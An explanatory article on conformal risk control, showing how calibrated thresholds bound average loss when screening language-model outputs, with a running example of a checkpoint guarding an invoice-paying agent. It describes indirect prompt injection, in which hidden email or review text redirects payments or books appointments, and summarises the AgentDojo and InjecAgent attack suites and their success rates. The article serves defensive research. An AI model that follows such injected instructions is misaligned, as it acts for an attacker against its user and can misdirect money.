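# Conformal risk control for language-model outputs: what a bound on average loss guarantees, and what it can miss

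## What does conformal risk control do for a language-model system?

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting the cut-off in an automated decision. It uses past cases whose outcomes people have checked to choose a cut-off that keeps the average harm, or loss, on the next case at or below a limit the user fixed beforehand. Developers of systems built on language models use it to decide which answers, individual factual claims, or commands to other software to let through. The method doesn't change the model. It needs a separate rating of how suspect each output is, but it sets no minimum standard for that rating. Because the method bounds only the average loss, some cases can still have large losses.

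### An agent that pays invoices

An agent is a language model that can operate other programs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent that has to pay an invoice. The agent reads the amount from an email, which also contains hidden instructions to send the payment to a new account. If the agent follows them, it issues a well-formed payment of the right amount to the wrong person, and something outside the agent has to stop the payment.

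The agent makes the payment through a tool call, a structured command made up of an operation and named arguments. A payment has an account and an amount; an email has a recipient, a body and perhaps attachments. An argument's role is the job it does in the call. An account or a recipient is a target, a password is a credential, and the body of a message is content. Untrusted text may properly affect content, since a summary of an email should reflect the email, but it should not determine where money goes. An argument is a violation when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent.

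A checkpoint can sit between the agent and the bank. Before it decides, a detector scores each argument, with higher scores for more suspect values. Rahman and colleagues compute the score by taking the argument's similarity to the untrusted text the agent has read, subtracting its similarity to the user's request, and rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. An account number that appears in the email but not in the request therefore scores high. But an honest supplier's account number may also appear only in the email, so honest and malicious values can get similar scores, and there may be no cut-off that separates them cleanly.

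The threshold is that cut-off. The checkpoint allows an argument whose score is at or below the threshold. Above it, the checkpoint blocks the argument, replaces it with a trusted value, or passes the matter to a person. Raising the threshold lets more through and can only add harm. (Much of the conformal literature turns the dial the other way, so that a larger value is the more cautious one.)

To say how much harm is acceptable, the user first needs a loss, which is a bounded number for how badly one case turned out, given what the checkpoint allowed. The simplest loss is 1 if the argument is a violation and the checkpoint allowed it, and 0 otherwise. Blocking an honest payment adds no loss, so a threshold low enough to block everything would have zero loss but be useless. The method therefore selects the highest threshold that is still acceptable. The risk is the expected loss, which for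 this 0-or-1 loss is the probability that an argument is a violation and the checkpoint allows it. The budget, α, is the highest risk the user will accept, such as 1%.

The threshold itself comes from the calibration set: n past cases that people have labelled and that nobody used to build the detector. For any candidate threshold, one can count what the loss on those cases would have been. Conformal risk control takes the highest threshold at which the average loss, after a small correction for the size of the sample, stays within the budget. Write $\hat\tau$ for that threshold and $L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)$ for the loss on the next, unlabelled case. The guarantee is then

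$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)\right] \le \alpha .$$

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable variables need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The two values tend to differ, so they are dependent, but swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

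For the invoice agent, exchangeability means that the labelled calls and tomorrow's call are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This assumption fails if attackers change their technique after calibration, or if the company switches the agent to a language model whose calls get different scores.

Under that assumption, the method is "distribution-free", meaning the user does not need to know or guess the data's distribution, such as how often attacks come, how long the emails are, or how scores spread. The guarantee does not depend on a good model or a large sample, but a poor model makes the method less useful. In ordinary conformal prediction, where the output is a set of possible answers, a poor model leads to very large sets. At a checkpoint, a poor score leads to a low threshold and many blocked payments.

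An experiment by Rahman and colleagues illustrates how little the bound depends on the detector. They calibrated thresholds for target arguments with two scores of different quality, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless argument (0.5 is pure guessing). The weaker score reached 0.71. The stronger reached 0.93, partly because it had access to the attacker's own text, so it serves only as a diagnostic. With a budget of 2%, violations that got through stayed at or below 0.3% under both scores for all six language models.

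A language model can state 99% confidence without being right 99 times in 100. Its stated confidence is even less reliable after a successful attack, because it comes from the same model that has just treated the attacker's text as an instruction. Conformal risk control can still use this figure as a score, because it takes the frequency of harm from the labels and uses only the order of the scores. If every score were doubled, the threshold would double too, and the checkpoint would allow the same arguments.

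Statisticians had this worry long before language models. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues complained in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* that most learning algorithms gave only "bare predictions" with no measure of confidence. Bayesian methods could supply one, but they required strong extra assumptions about how the data arose and could be badly misleading when those assumptions failed.

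### From prediction sets to risk control

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s, building on older work on tolerance regions, which are sets that contain a chosen share of a population. Their early versions were slow because they had to repeat the computation for every new example. Papadopoulos and colleagues solved this with split conformal prediction, which divides the data into two parts. They trained the model once on one part and used the other, the calibration set, to measure its errors on cases it had not seen. They tested the method on Boston house prices, with 382 examples for training and 99 for calibration, over 100 random splits. Intervals built for 99% confidence contained the true price between 98.8% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the variant.

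Split conformal prediction controls how often the true answer falls outside the predicted set, but it doesn't account for some misses being worse than others. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a brain scan, where missing a stroke might carry a loss of 100 and missing a normal result a loss of 0.1. The paper's method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk, or average loss, at each setting and uses only settings where the bound is below α. For all but a small share δ of possible calibration sets, the true risk is then at most α. This guarantee requires the loss to move in only one direction as the setting increases.

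Later in 2021, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Learn then Test* by treating the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting, the hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α. The method computes a p-value from the calibration data and corrects for the number of candidates tested. The user may then pick any setting whose hypothesis is rejected. This more general method loses some statistical power when there are many candidates, but testing them in a sensible order recovers much of it.

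In the 2022 preprint *Conformal Risk Control*, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Adam Fisch, Lihua Lei and Tal Schuster returned to losses that move in one direction and bounded the expected loss directly. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the true answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. In one of their four tests, a model marked growths in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of the growth's pixels that it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1 on the expected loss, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.0987. Another test applied the method to question answering, so its uses included language from the beginning.

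In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) describe the algorithm as simpler than the 2021 methods and as needing far less data. Its guarantee holds on average over all calibration sets, whereas the earlier guarantees hold for most individual sets, and this difference matters to a company that will draw only one.

### A thousand tool calls

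The user has to choose which loss to use. Suppose a company's agent has issued 1,000 tool calls, each with eight arguments. One call in five is a payment. Each payment has exactly one account argument, and the other calls have none. The remaining arguments hold values such as amounts, dates, references and message texts. Reviewers have marked each argument as a violation or not, and a detector has scored each one, so the log of these calls can serve as a calibration set.

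The company has to define a "case" before it can compute a threshold. If it treats each call as a case, it needs a single loss for the call's eight arguments, and the obvious choice is the fraction of those arguments that are violations the checkpoint allowed. It could instead treat each argument as a case, perhaps with a separate threshold for accounts. Both definitions lead to valid guarantees, but the guarantees cover different quantities. An average over the whole call can stay low while the account argument, which is rare and dangerous, remains badly protected.

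### Prompt injection and the two test suites

The attack on the invoice agent is a prompt injection, in which someone tries to take over a language model's behaviour by placing instructions in text the model will process. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that models lack a formal way to tell the two apart. In a direct injection the user types the instructions, while in an indirect one they arrive in an email, web page or file that the agent opens during a legitimate task. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for reviews of a dentist. One "review" is actually an instruction to book an appointment, and an agent that follows it books without the user's consent.

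Some defences look for injected text, some train the model to give it less weight, and others enforce fixed rules about which data may reach which argument. Rahman and colleagues say the rule-based systems offer strong guarantees but generally lack an adjustable budget and a statistical bound on the remaining violations. A calibrated threshold provides both and can be added to most other defences.

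Research on calibrated tool calls needs recorded attacks with known outcomes, and two public test suites supply them. AgentDojo is a set of simulated workplaces. The agent has real tools to call, the state of the mailbox or bank account changes as it acts, and a complete run on one task, an episode, can take many calls. Each security case pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. In the banking suite the user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, which come from pairing every user task in a suite with every attacker goal in it:

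| AgentDojo suite | What the agent handles | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | email, calendar, cloud files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | team messages, web pages, files | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | flights, hotels, restaurants, car rental | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | payments, statements | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Ordinary program code checks whether the attack worked by inspecting the state of the simulated accounts afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The suite has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. The experiments in *StepGuard* (2026) use both this suite and AgentDyn, a newer one with longer workflows.

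InjecAgent is simpler than AgentDojo. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions try to cause direct harm, such as a money transfer or an unlocked front door, and 32 try to steal private data. The test has no live environment. It gives the agent the poisoned text as a ready-made tool response, as if the agent had already fetched it, and checks what the agent does next. This makes the cases easy to run but leaves out the planning an agent does in AgentDojo. In 2024, Zhan and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4 carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, a figure that describes the models of that time.

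Both suites are useful for calibration because their designers wrote the attacks. The attacker's goal is on record, so a program can label an argument by checking whether it follows that goal. A company with real traffic would have to pay reviewers to do this. But the mix of cases is very different from ordinary traffic. In the data that Rahman and colleagues drew from the two suites, attacks were aimed at roughly 85% to 94% of the target arguments. A company whose agent encounters an injection in one of every thousand emails could not treat those cases as exchangeable with its own.

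## How is the threshold computed, and why does the bound hold?

Conformal risk control sets the highest threshold at which the average loss on the calibration set stays within the budget, counting one imaginary bad case along with the real ones. Without the imaginary case, the threshold would let slightly too much through. Suppose a company with a budget of 1% has labelled 50 payments, all violations with different scores. A threshold just below the lowest score blocks them all, so their average loss is zero. But the next violation is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest score of the 51, so it gets under the threshold with probability 1/51, or about 2%, which is twice the budget.

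### The calculation

Number the calibration cases from 1 to n, and write $L_i(\tau)$ for the loss of case i when the threshold is τ. Let B be the largest loss that any case can have, which is 1 for a 0-or-1 loss. The user also fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance, such as every hundredth from 0 to 1. The calculation has five steps:

1. Score every calibration case with the detector that the checkpoint will use.
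2. For each candidate threshold, add up the losses of the n cases.
3. Add B to the total, as if one more case had gone as badly as possible.
4. Divide by n + 1.
5. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, block everything.

As a formula, this is

$$\hat\tau = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

In their 2022 preprint, Angelopoulos and colleagues state the rule in the opposite direction. Their parameter, λ, is a level of caution, so they take the smallest λ that qualifies. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare the plain calibration average with a slightly reduced budget, $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$. For losses between 0 and 1, this is the same inequality rearranged.

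With a 0-or-1 loss, the user can find the threshold by counting violations. A threshold that lets k of the calibration violations through qualifies if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, so k can be at most α(n + 1) − 1. With 199 cases and a budget of 5%, the limit is 200 × 0.05 − 1 = 9 violations. The user sorts the violations by score from lowest to highest and sets the threshold as high as possible while keeping it below the tenth score. With a budget of 1%, only one violation may get through. The table gives the limit for other sample sizes.

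| Calibration cases | Violations let through, 5% budget | 1% budget | 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0 | no threshold qualifies |
| 199 | 9 | 1 | no threshold qualifies |
| 999 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 499 | 99 | 9 |

Rahman and colleagues define the threshold as the supremum of the qualifying values, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds, rather than choosing it from a fixed list of candidates. With a 0-or-1 loss, the supremum is the score of the first violation over the limit, so a checkpoint that allows scores equal to the threshold will allow that violation too. This does no harm if scores never tie, because the next case then has no chance of scoring exactly at the threshold. But suppose that 20 of 199 calibration cases are violations and the detector gives each a score of 0.5. Every threshold below 0.5 blocks them all, so with a 5% budget the supremum is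 0.5, and a threshold of exactly 0.5 lets all 20 through. Setting the threshold just below the supremum avoids this. Ties are likely when the detector produces only a few distinct values, as when a language model gives marks out of ten.

### The smallest budget the data can support

The calculation always adds B, so the result can't fall below B/(n + 1), even at a threshold that lets no violations through. For losses between 0 and 1, the smallest certifiable budget is 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 1% needs at least 99 calibration cases and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999. With 98 cases, the smallest possible result is 1/99, or about 1.01%, so a checkpoint with a 1% budget has to block everything, even if its detector separates honest and malicious values perfectly.

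The smallest budget a user can certify depends on what the user counts as a case. For the company with 1,000 logged tool calls, it is about 0.1% if each call is a case. If the company calibrates a separate threshold for accounts, it has only the 200 account arguments from its payments, and the smallest budget rises to about 0.5%. In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, the calibration sets held between 145 and 531 target arguments, depending on the language model. The smallest certifiable budget for targets was therefore between 0.2% and 0.7%, low enough to certify the 1% they wanted.

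The calculation uses the number of labelled cases, whether or not any of them is a violation. If a company labels 99 arguments and finds no violations, every threshold gives a result of exactly 1%, so with a 1% budget the checkpoint will allow everything. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. If 2% of all arguments are violations, about 14% of sets of 99 will contain none, and the company will then run a risk of 2%. The other sets give a lower threshold, and the average over all sets stays within 1%.

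### The proof

If we already knew how the next case would turn out, we could pool all n + 1 cases and take the highest threshold, τ\*, at which their plain average loss is at most α. We can't compute τ\* in practice, but it is easy to show that its expected loss is at most α and that the real threshold is at least as safe.

The real threshold, $\hat\tau$, is never higher than τ\*. The calculation of $\hat\tau$ sets the next case's loss to B, the most it can be, so any threshold that passes the company's test also passes the test on the pooled cases. $\hat\tau$ therefore passes the pooled test, and τ\* is the highest threshold that does.

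Monotonicity requires that raising the threshold never reduces the loss. Since $\hat\tau$ is no higher than τ\*, the next case has at most as much loss at $\hat\tau$ as at τ\*. The proof uses monotonicity only for this comparison.

It remains to find the expected loss at τ\*, and here exchangeability comes in. The value of τ\* depends on which cases are in the pool but not on their order. Given the pool, the next case is equally likely to be any of its n + 1 members, so its expected loss at τ\* is simply the pool's average loss there. By the choice of τ\*, this average is at most α. Put together,

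$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\tau^*)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\tau^*)\right] \le \alpha .$$

With 199 calibration cases, one new case and a budget of 5%, τ\* lets through at most 10 violations out of 200. The chance that the new case is one of them is at most 10/200. The company doesn't know whether it is, so it allows only nine violations among its own 199 cases.

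None of these steps depends on the quality of the detector, but the theorem requires the loss of every case to be at most α at the most cautious setting, which is the fallback when no threshold qualifies. A checkpoint meets this condition because blocking everything has zero loss. A system might not meet it if withholding an output also causes harm.

### How much of the budget goes unused

A checkpoint that blocked every payment would satisfy the bound as well, so it matters how close the method gets to the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is also at least

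$$\alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1}.$$

With a budget of 5%, this puts the expected loss between 4% and 5% for 199 cases, and between 4.9% and 5% for 1,999 cases.

The lower bound needs stronger assumptions than the upper one. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, losses can't be negative, and for any fixed threshold, the probability that a case's loss jumps exactly there must be zero. For a checkpoint, the last condition means that no single score can have a positive probability. The theorem also implicitly assumes that allowing everything would exceed the budget. If only 1% of a company's arguments are violations, its risk can't exceed 1% at any threshold, so most of a 5% budget will go unused.

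The factor of 2 has two sources. The calculation allows for a bad case that may not happen, which can leave the average loss up to B/(n + 1) below the limit. The total loss also rises in jumps as the threshold goes up, so the rule may have to stop just before a jump that would exceed the limit. This can widen the gap by almost as much again.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the factor can't be reduced in general. One instance has 1,999 calibration cases and a budget slightly under 5%. Near the threshold the rule chooses, each case has a loss of either 0 or 0.99. After a loss of 1 is added for the imaginary bad case, the calibration losses may total slightly less than 99. A hundred cases with a loss of 0.99 would total exactly 99, just over the limit, so the rule stops at 99 such cases, with a total of 98.01. The expected loss is then about 4.9%, almost exactly 2/2,000 below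 the budget.

The results of all four tests in the 2022 preprint fell within this narrow band. The last column is the average over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Test | Calibration cases | Budget | Lower bound | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growths in gut images | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0980 | 0.0987 |
| Objects in photographs | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.0996 |
| Image categories in a hierarchy | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0499 |
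| Question answering | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2992 | 0.2996 |

### Ordinary conformal prediction as a special case

Conformal prediction scores every possible answer by how badly it fits the model's prediction and keeps those that score at or below a cut-off. Here a higher cut-off is more cautious because it makes the set of kept answers larger.

A miss happens when the true answer scores above the cut-off. If each miss has a loss of 1, conformal risk control uses the lowest cut-off at which the number of misses plus one, divided by n + 1, is at most α. With n = 199 cases and α = 0.05, at most nine misses are allowed, so the cut-off is the 190th smallest score. Ordinary conformal prediction gives the same cut-off because it uses the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, which is 200 × 0.95 = 190.

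The limit on small budgets also applies here. In the Boston house-price experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues had 99 calibration examples, the minimum for 99% confidence, so the cut-off had to be the largest of the 99 errors.

When scores never tie, the lower bound for this loss is α − 1/(n + 1), which is slightly tighter than in the general case. A miss always has a loss of 1, so the partial losses that produced the factor of 2 can't occur.

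### When letting more through can lower the loss

The checkpoint's loss is monotone only because blocking an honest payment adds no loss. Many quantities that people want to control are not monotone. A common example is the error rate among the answers a system gives. Suppose a question-answering system withholds answers that look doubtful. At a strict threshold it gives 10 answers, of which 2 are wrong, so the error rate is 20%. At a looser threshold it gives 40 answers, of which 4 are wrong, so the error rate drops to 10%.

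Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, turn this rate into an average loss. Each wrong answer the system gives has a loss of 1 − α, each correct one has a loss of −α, and each withheld one has a loss of 0. The error rate among given answers is at most α exactly when the expected loss is at most zero. Raising the threshold can now increase or decrease the loss, since each additional correct answer lowers it and each additional wrong one raises it.

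Without monotonicity, the comparison between $\hat\tau$ and τ\* fails, and the guarantee can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed this in 2022 with an artificial example. The strictest threshold on a long list has zero loss. At every other threshold, each case has a loss of 0 or 1, decided by a separate toss of the same coin. These other thresholds are all equally good, but if the list is long enough, one of them will have a low average loss on the calibration set by chance. The rule will choose that threshold, but its expected loss on the next case is still the coin's average.

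With a fair coin, 19 calibration cases and a budget of 20%, a threshold qualifies if at most 3 of its 19 tosses are losses, which has a probability of 0.22%. If the list has 100 such thresholds, the expected loss on the next case is about 10%, still within the budget. With 1,000 thresholds it is about 45%, and it approaches 50% as the list grows. If the coin is biased towards losses and the list is longer still, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

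### Forcing the loss to be monotone

The 2022 preprint also offers a repair called monotonizing. For each case, the user replaces the loss at each threshold with the case's largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This new loss never falls as the threshold rises, so the ordinary rule controls it. Because the new loss is never smaller than the original, the rule controls the original loss too.

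The repair makes the rule much stricter when the loss often falls. In the coin example, almost every case has a loss of 1 at one or more of the first few thresholds, and its repaired loss stays at 1 from then on, so the rule settles at or very near the strictest setting. For the question-answering loss, the repair is useless. A correct answer has a loss of 0 while the system withholds it, and its repaired loss can't fall below 0 when the system gives it, so correct answers no longer offset wrong ones. The average repaired loss is therefore never below zero, and the added bad case pushes it above zero at every threshold.

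A milder version leaves the individual losses unchanged and makes only their average monotone. A threshold then qualifies only if the average calibration loss is acceptable at that threshold and at every stricter one. This fixes the problem in the coin example, because a threshold that passes by luck no longer qualifies if any stricter one fails. But the proof covers only the limit as the number of independent calibration cases grows. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues didn't know whether the method also controls the risk for a fixed number of cases.

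Lin and Dong use this milder version for question answering. The candidate list has to leave out thresholds at which the system gives almost no answers, because when it gives none, the average loss is exactly zero and the correction alone puts it over the target. They tested the method with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about conversations and on multiple-choice medical questions. With a target error rate of 15%, 14.3% of the system's answers were wrong on the first set and 13.8% on the second. It answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions, respectively. A more cautious method based on confidence bounds answered 6 to 7 percentage points fewer. Both error rates are just under the target, but they come from only two datasets and don't fill the gap in the theory.

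### Guarantees from stability

Two papers from 2026 give guarantees for a fixed sample size without changing the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) starts from the idea that a procedure is safe if no single case has much influence on the result.

Suppose we leave out each of the n + 1 cases (the n calibration cases and the new one) in turn, choose a threshold from the remaining n, and record the loss of the omitted case at that threshold. By exchangeability, the expected average of these losses equals the expected loss on the new case. Suppose we also choose a single reference threshold from all n + 1 cases together. The procedure is β-stable if the expected leave-one-out average exceeds the expected average loss at the reference threshold by at most β. If the procedure is β-stable and the expected loss at the reference threshold is at most α − β,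 the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

For a monotone loss, the reference threshold is τ\* and β is zero, so the argument reduces to the classic proof. Monotonicity matters there only because it makes the procedure stable, and stability is what controls the risk, so another source of stability can replace it. The procedure is unstable in the coin example, because dropping one case can switch the rule from one threshold that did well by chance to another whose losses are unrelated to the first's.

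Angelopoulos derives values of β for several kinds of loss. If the loss changes smoothly with the threshold and its average crosses the budget at a clear slope, β shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1). For a classifier that can abstain, the bound on β is

$$\beta = \frac{2\max\{\alpha,\, 1-\alpha\}\;\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

Here the cases are ranked by the classifier's confidence, and K is the largest number of places the threshold moves when one case is removed. K tends to be small if the confidence scores put most of the errors at the bottom of the ranking. It can be large if the error rate stays near the budget over a long stretch of the ranking, because removing one case can then move the threshold from one end of the stretch to the other.

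Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration set, then runs the ordinary rule with a budget of α − β. There is no proof yet that the estimate is reliable. In a test with an image classifier, 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% accuracy on the images it classified, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% with the ordinary rule and slightly above it with the corrected rule. In another test, which aimed to limit the share of wrongly marked pixels in gut images, the estimate was only 0.00007 and the correction made no visible difference. Both losses are non-monotone, but they change far less erratically with the threshold than a series of coin tosses would.

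### The price of searching a grid

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, make no assumption about stability. They treat the failure as a side effect of searching through many candidates. The calibration average at any one threshold differs from the true risk by chance, typically by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Among m thresholds, the largest of these errors grows with m, but slowly. If the rule picks a threshold whose calibration average is within the budget, its true risk can exceed the budget by at most the largest error. If $\ell$ stands for $\log(2m)$, that excess is on average no more than

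$$D = \frac{B}{\sqrt{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\ell} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\ell}}\right),$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$. The result requires independent cases, and the true risk at the strictest threshold has to be within the budget. To get a bound of exactly α, the user runs the rule with the smaller budget α − D, and the strictest threshold must then satisfy that smaller budget.

The same paper shows that the ordinary rule can't do better than this rate in general. In its counterexample, every threshold except the strictest has a true risk slightly above α. With enough such thresholds, at least one is likely to look acceptable on the calibration data, and the resulting excess over α is again of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$. This leaves open whether another way of choosing the threshold could do better. If the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, a bound of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ holds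 however fine the grid is.

The correction D is large relative to a small budget. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, D is 0.056, more than five times a budget of 1%. It takes almost 32,000 cases for D to drop below 1% and leave any of that budget, whereas a monotone loss needs 99. Doubling the number of thresholds raises the requirement only to about 35,000 cases, so the requirement is high mainly because the loss is not monotone, and much less because the grid is fine.

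Aldirawi and colleagues tested the correction on an object detector, using a loss that penalised both missed objects and excess detections. The budget was 0.33, with 2,500 calibration cases and 200 thresholds. The ordinary rule had an average loss close to 0.33 even though the loss was non-monotone. The loss exceeded the budget in about 48% of the random splits, as expected when the average is so close to the budget. The correction reduced this share to about 1% but raised the average number of detections per image from 5.1 to 8.7. Monotonizing each loss instead reduced the share to 2%, with an average of 12.6 detections per image.

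The exact guarantee does not cover these figures. D is about 0.037 in this setting, which lowers the budget to about 0.29, but the measured risk at the strictest threshold was about 0.32, so the condition for the exact bound appears to fail. The average loss of the corrected rule, about 0.31, was still within the original budget.

A user can often avoid the problem by controlling the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. This loss is monotone, because withholding an answer can never increase it, and 99 labelled questions are enough for a budget of 1%. But if the system answers only one question in ten, wrong answers to 1% of all questions make up 10% of the answers it gives. To limit the share of given answers that are wrong, a user needs one of the methods for non-monotone losses or a high-probability method such as the one in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive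 Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026).

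## What does a 1% bound promise, and what does it leave open?

A 1% bound limits the average loss over every calibration set the company might have drawn and every case that might come next. But the company draws only one calibration set, and its average loss with that set can be far from 1% even though the bound holds. The same is true of the average loss among the actions its agent carries out, which worry the company more than the ones the checkpoint blocks, and among customers who differ greatly from the average one. A single loss can also be far larger than 1%, and could be large enough to ruin the company.

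### One calibration set out of many

With 199 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the rule sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest violation score. The position of that score fixes the checkpoint's true risk, which is the share of all future cases in which a violation gets through. If the cases are independent, scores never tie and violations are common enough for a tenth one to turn up, the true risk follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution. This is the distribution of the tenth-smallest of 199 numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

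The mean of that distribution is 10/200, which equals the 5% budget. But about 46% of calibration sets lead to a true risk above 5%, and one in twenty leads to a risk above 7.7%. A larger calibration set makes the overshoots smaller but not less frequent. With 1,999 cases, 49% of sets still lead to a risk above 5%, although only one in twenty leads to a risk above about 5.8%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same law for ordinary conformal prediction in their textbook. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a calibration goes badly wrong. The law requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. If a company shuffles a finite pool of 200 cases and calibrates on 199 of them, those 199 determine which case is left, so the risk given the calibration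 set is either 0 or 1. The average risk over all shuffles still stays within the budget.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, measured how often conformal risk control exceeds its target. They used it to limit the share of objects that a model missed in photographs. With 1,000 calibration images, the share missed exceeded the target in 43.76% of 10,000 random splits of the data. In a simulation with only 10 calibration cases and a target of 40%, the average risk was about 34%, but 21% of the trials exceeded the target. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which limits the average risk across trials rather than the risk in each one.

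### Bounds that hold for most calibration sets

Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test instead keep the true risk within α for all but a share δ of calibration sets. For a 0-or-1 loss, the sharpest tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes straight from the binomial distribution. If k of n independent cases are failures, the bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only δ. With no failures at all, it certifies a budget α as soon as

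$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta .$$

Certifying a 1% budget at 95% confidence takes 299 calibration cases if no violation gets through. One missed violation raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628. The table compares the smallest calibration sets that can certify a budget with no missed violations.

| Budget | On average over calibration sets | With 95% confidence | With 99% confidence |
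|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For the company with 200 logged account arguments, requiring 95% confidence raises the smallest budget it can certify from 0.5% to 1.5%, even with a perfect detector.

The stronger promise also leaves part of the budget unused. With 199 cases, a budget of 5% and 95% confidence, the rule may allow only four violations instead of nine. The expected loss is then 2.5%, half the budget. With 1,999 cases, the limit is 83 violations instead of 99, and the expected loss is 4.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as running the ordinary method with a smaller budget, and the reduction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

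Snell and Griffiths connect the two kinds of promise. They take the n calibration losses at a given threshold, add one loss of the maximum size B, and give these n + 1 losses random weights that sum to 1, with every set of weights equally likely. The weighted sum represents what the true risk might be. Its mean is exactly the quantity that conformal risk control requires to be within the budget. Snell and Griffiths instead require the weighted sum itself to be within the budget with 95% probability.

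On the photographs, this rule exceeded the target in 5.11% of splits and kept an average of 3.04 labels per image, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control. Risk-controlling prediction sets never exceeded the target but kept an average of 3.57 labels. This version of the method used Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is often loose, so many of the extra labels were unnecessary.

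A firm that calibrates hundreds of separate checkpoints can reasonably rely on the bound on average loss, because checkpoints that fall below the bound offset those that exceed it. A company with one checkpoint has no others to offset an overshoot, so the high-probability version of the bound is closer to what it needs.

### A share of proposals or a share of actions

The risk in the earlier examples is the probability of a joint event: a proposal is harmful and the checkpoint lets it through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the checkpoint lets 400 through, and 10 of those are harmful. Harmful executed actions make up 1% of the proposals but 2.5% of the actions the agent carried out. In general,

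$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{executed}) = \frac{P(\text{harmful and executed})}{P(\text{executed})},$$

so a joint budget of 1% permits a harmful share of 2.5% among executed actions when the checkpoint lets 40% through. A phrase such as "the rate of harmful executed actions", for which users of *CORA* (2026), a safety controller for agents that operate phones, set a budget, could describe either quantity.

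A third possible denominator is the number of harmful proposals. If 20 of the 1,000 proposals were harmful, the checkpoint in this example stopped only half of them, although it met a joint budget of 1%. A security team may well care most about the share of attacks that get through. The company can easily control this share by calibrating on violations alone and assigning a loss of 1 to each one that gets through. The loss is monotone, so the ordinary rule applies, but a budget of 1% now requires at least 99 labelled violations.

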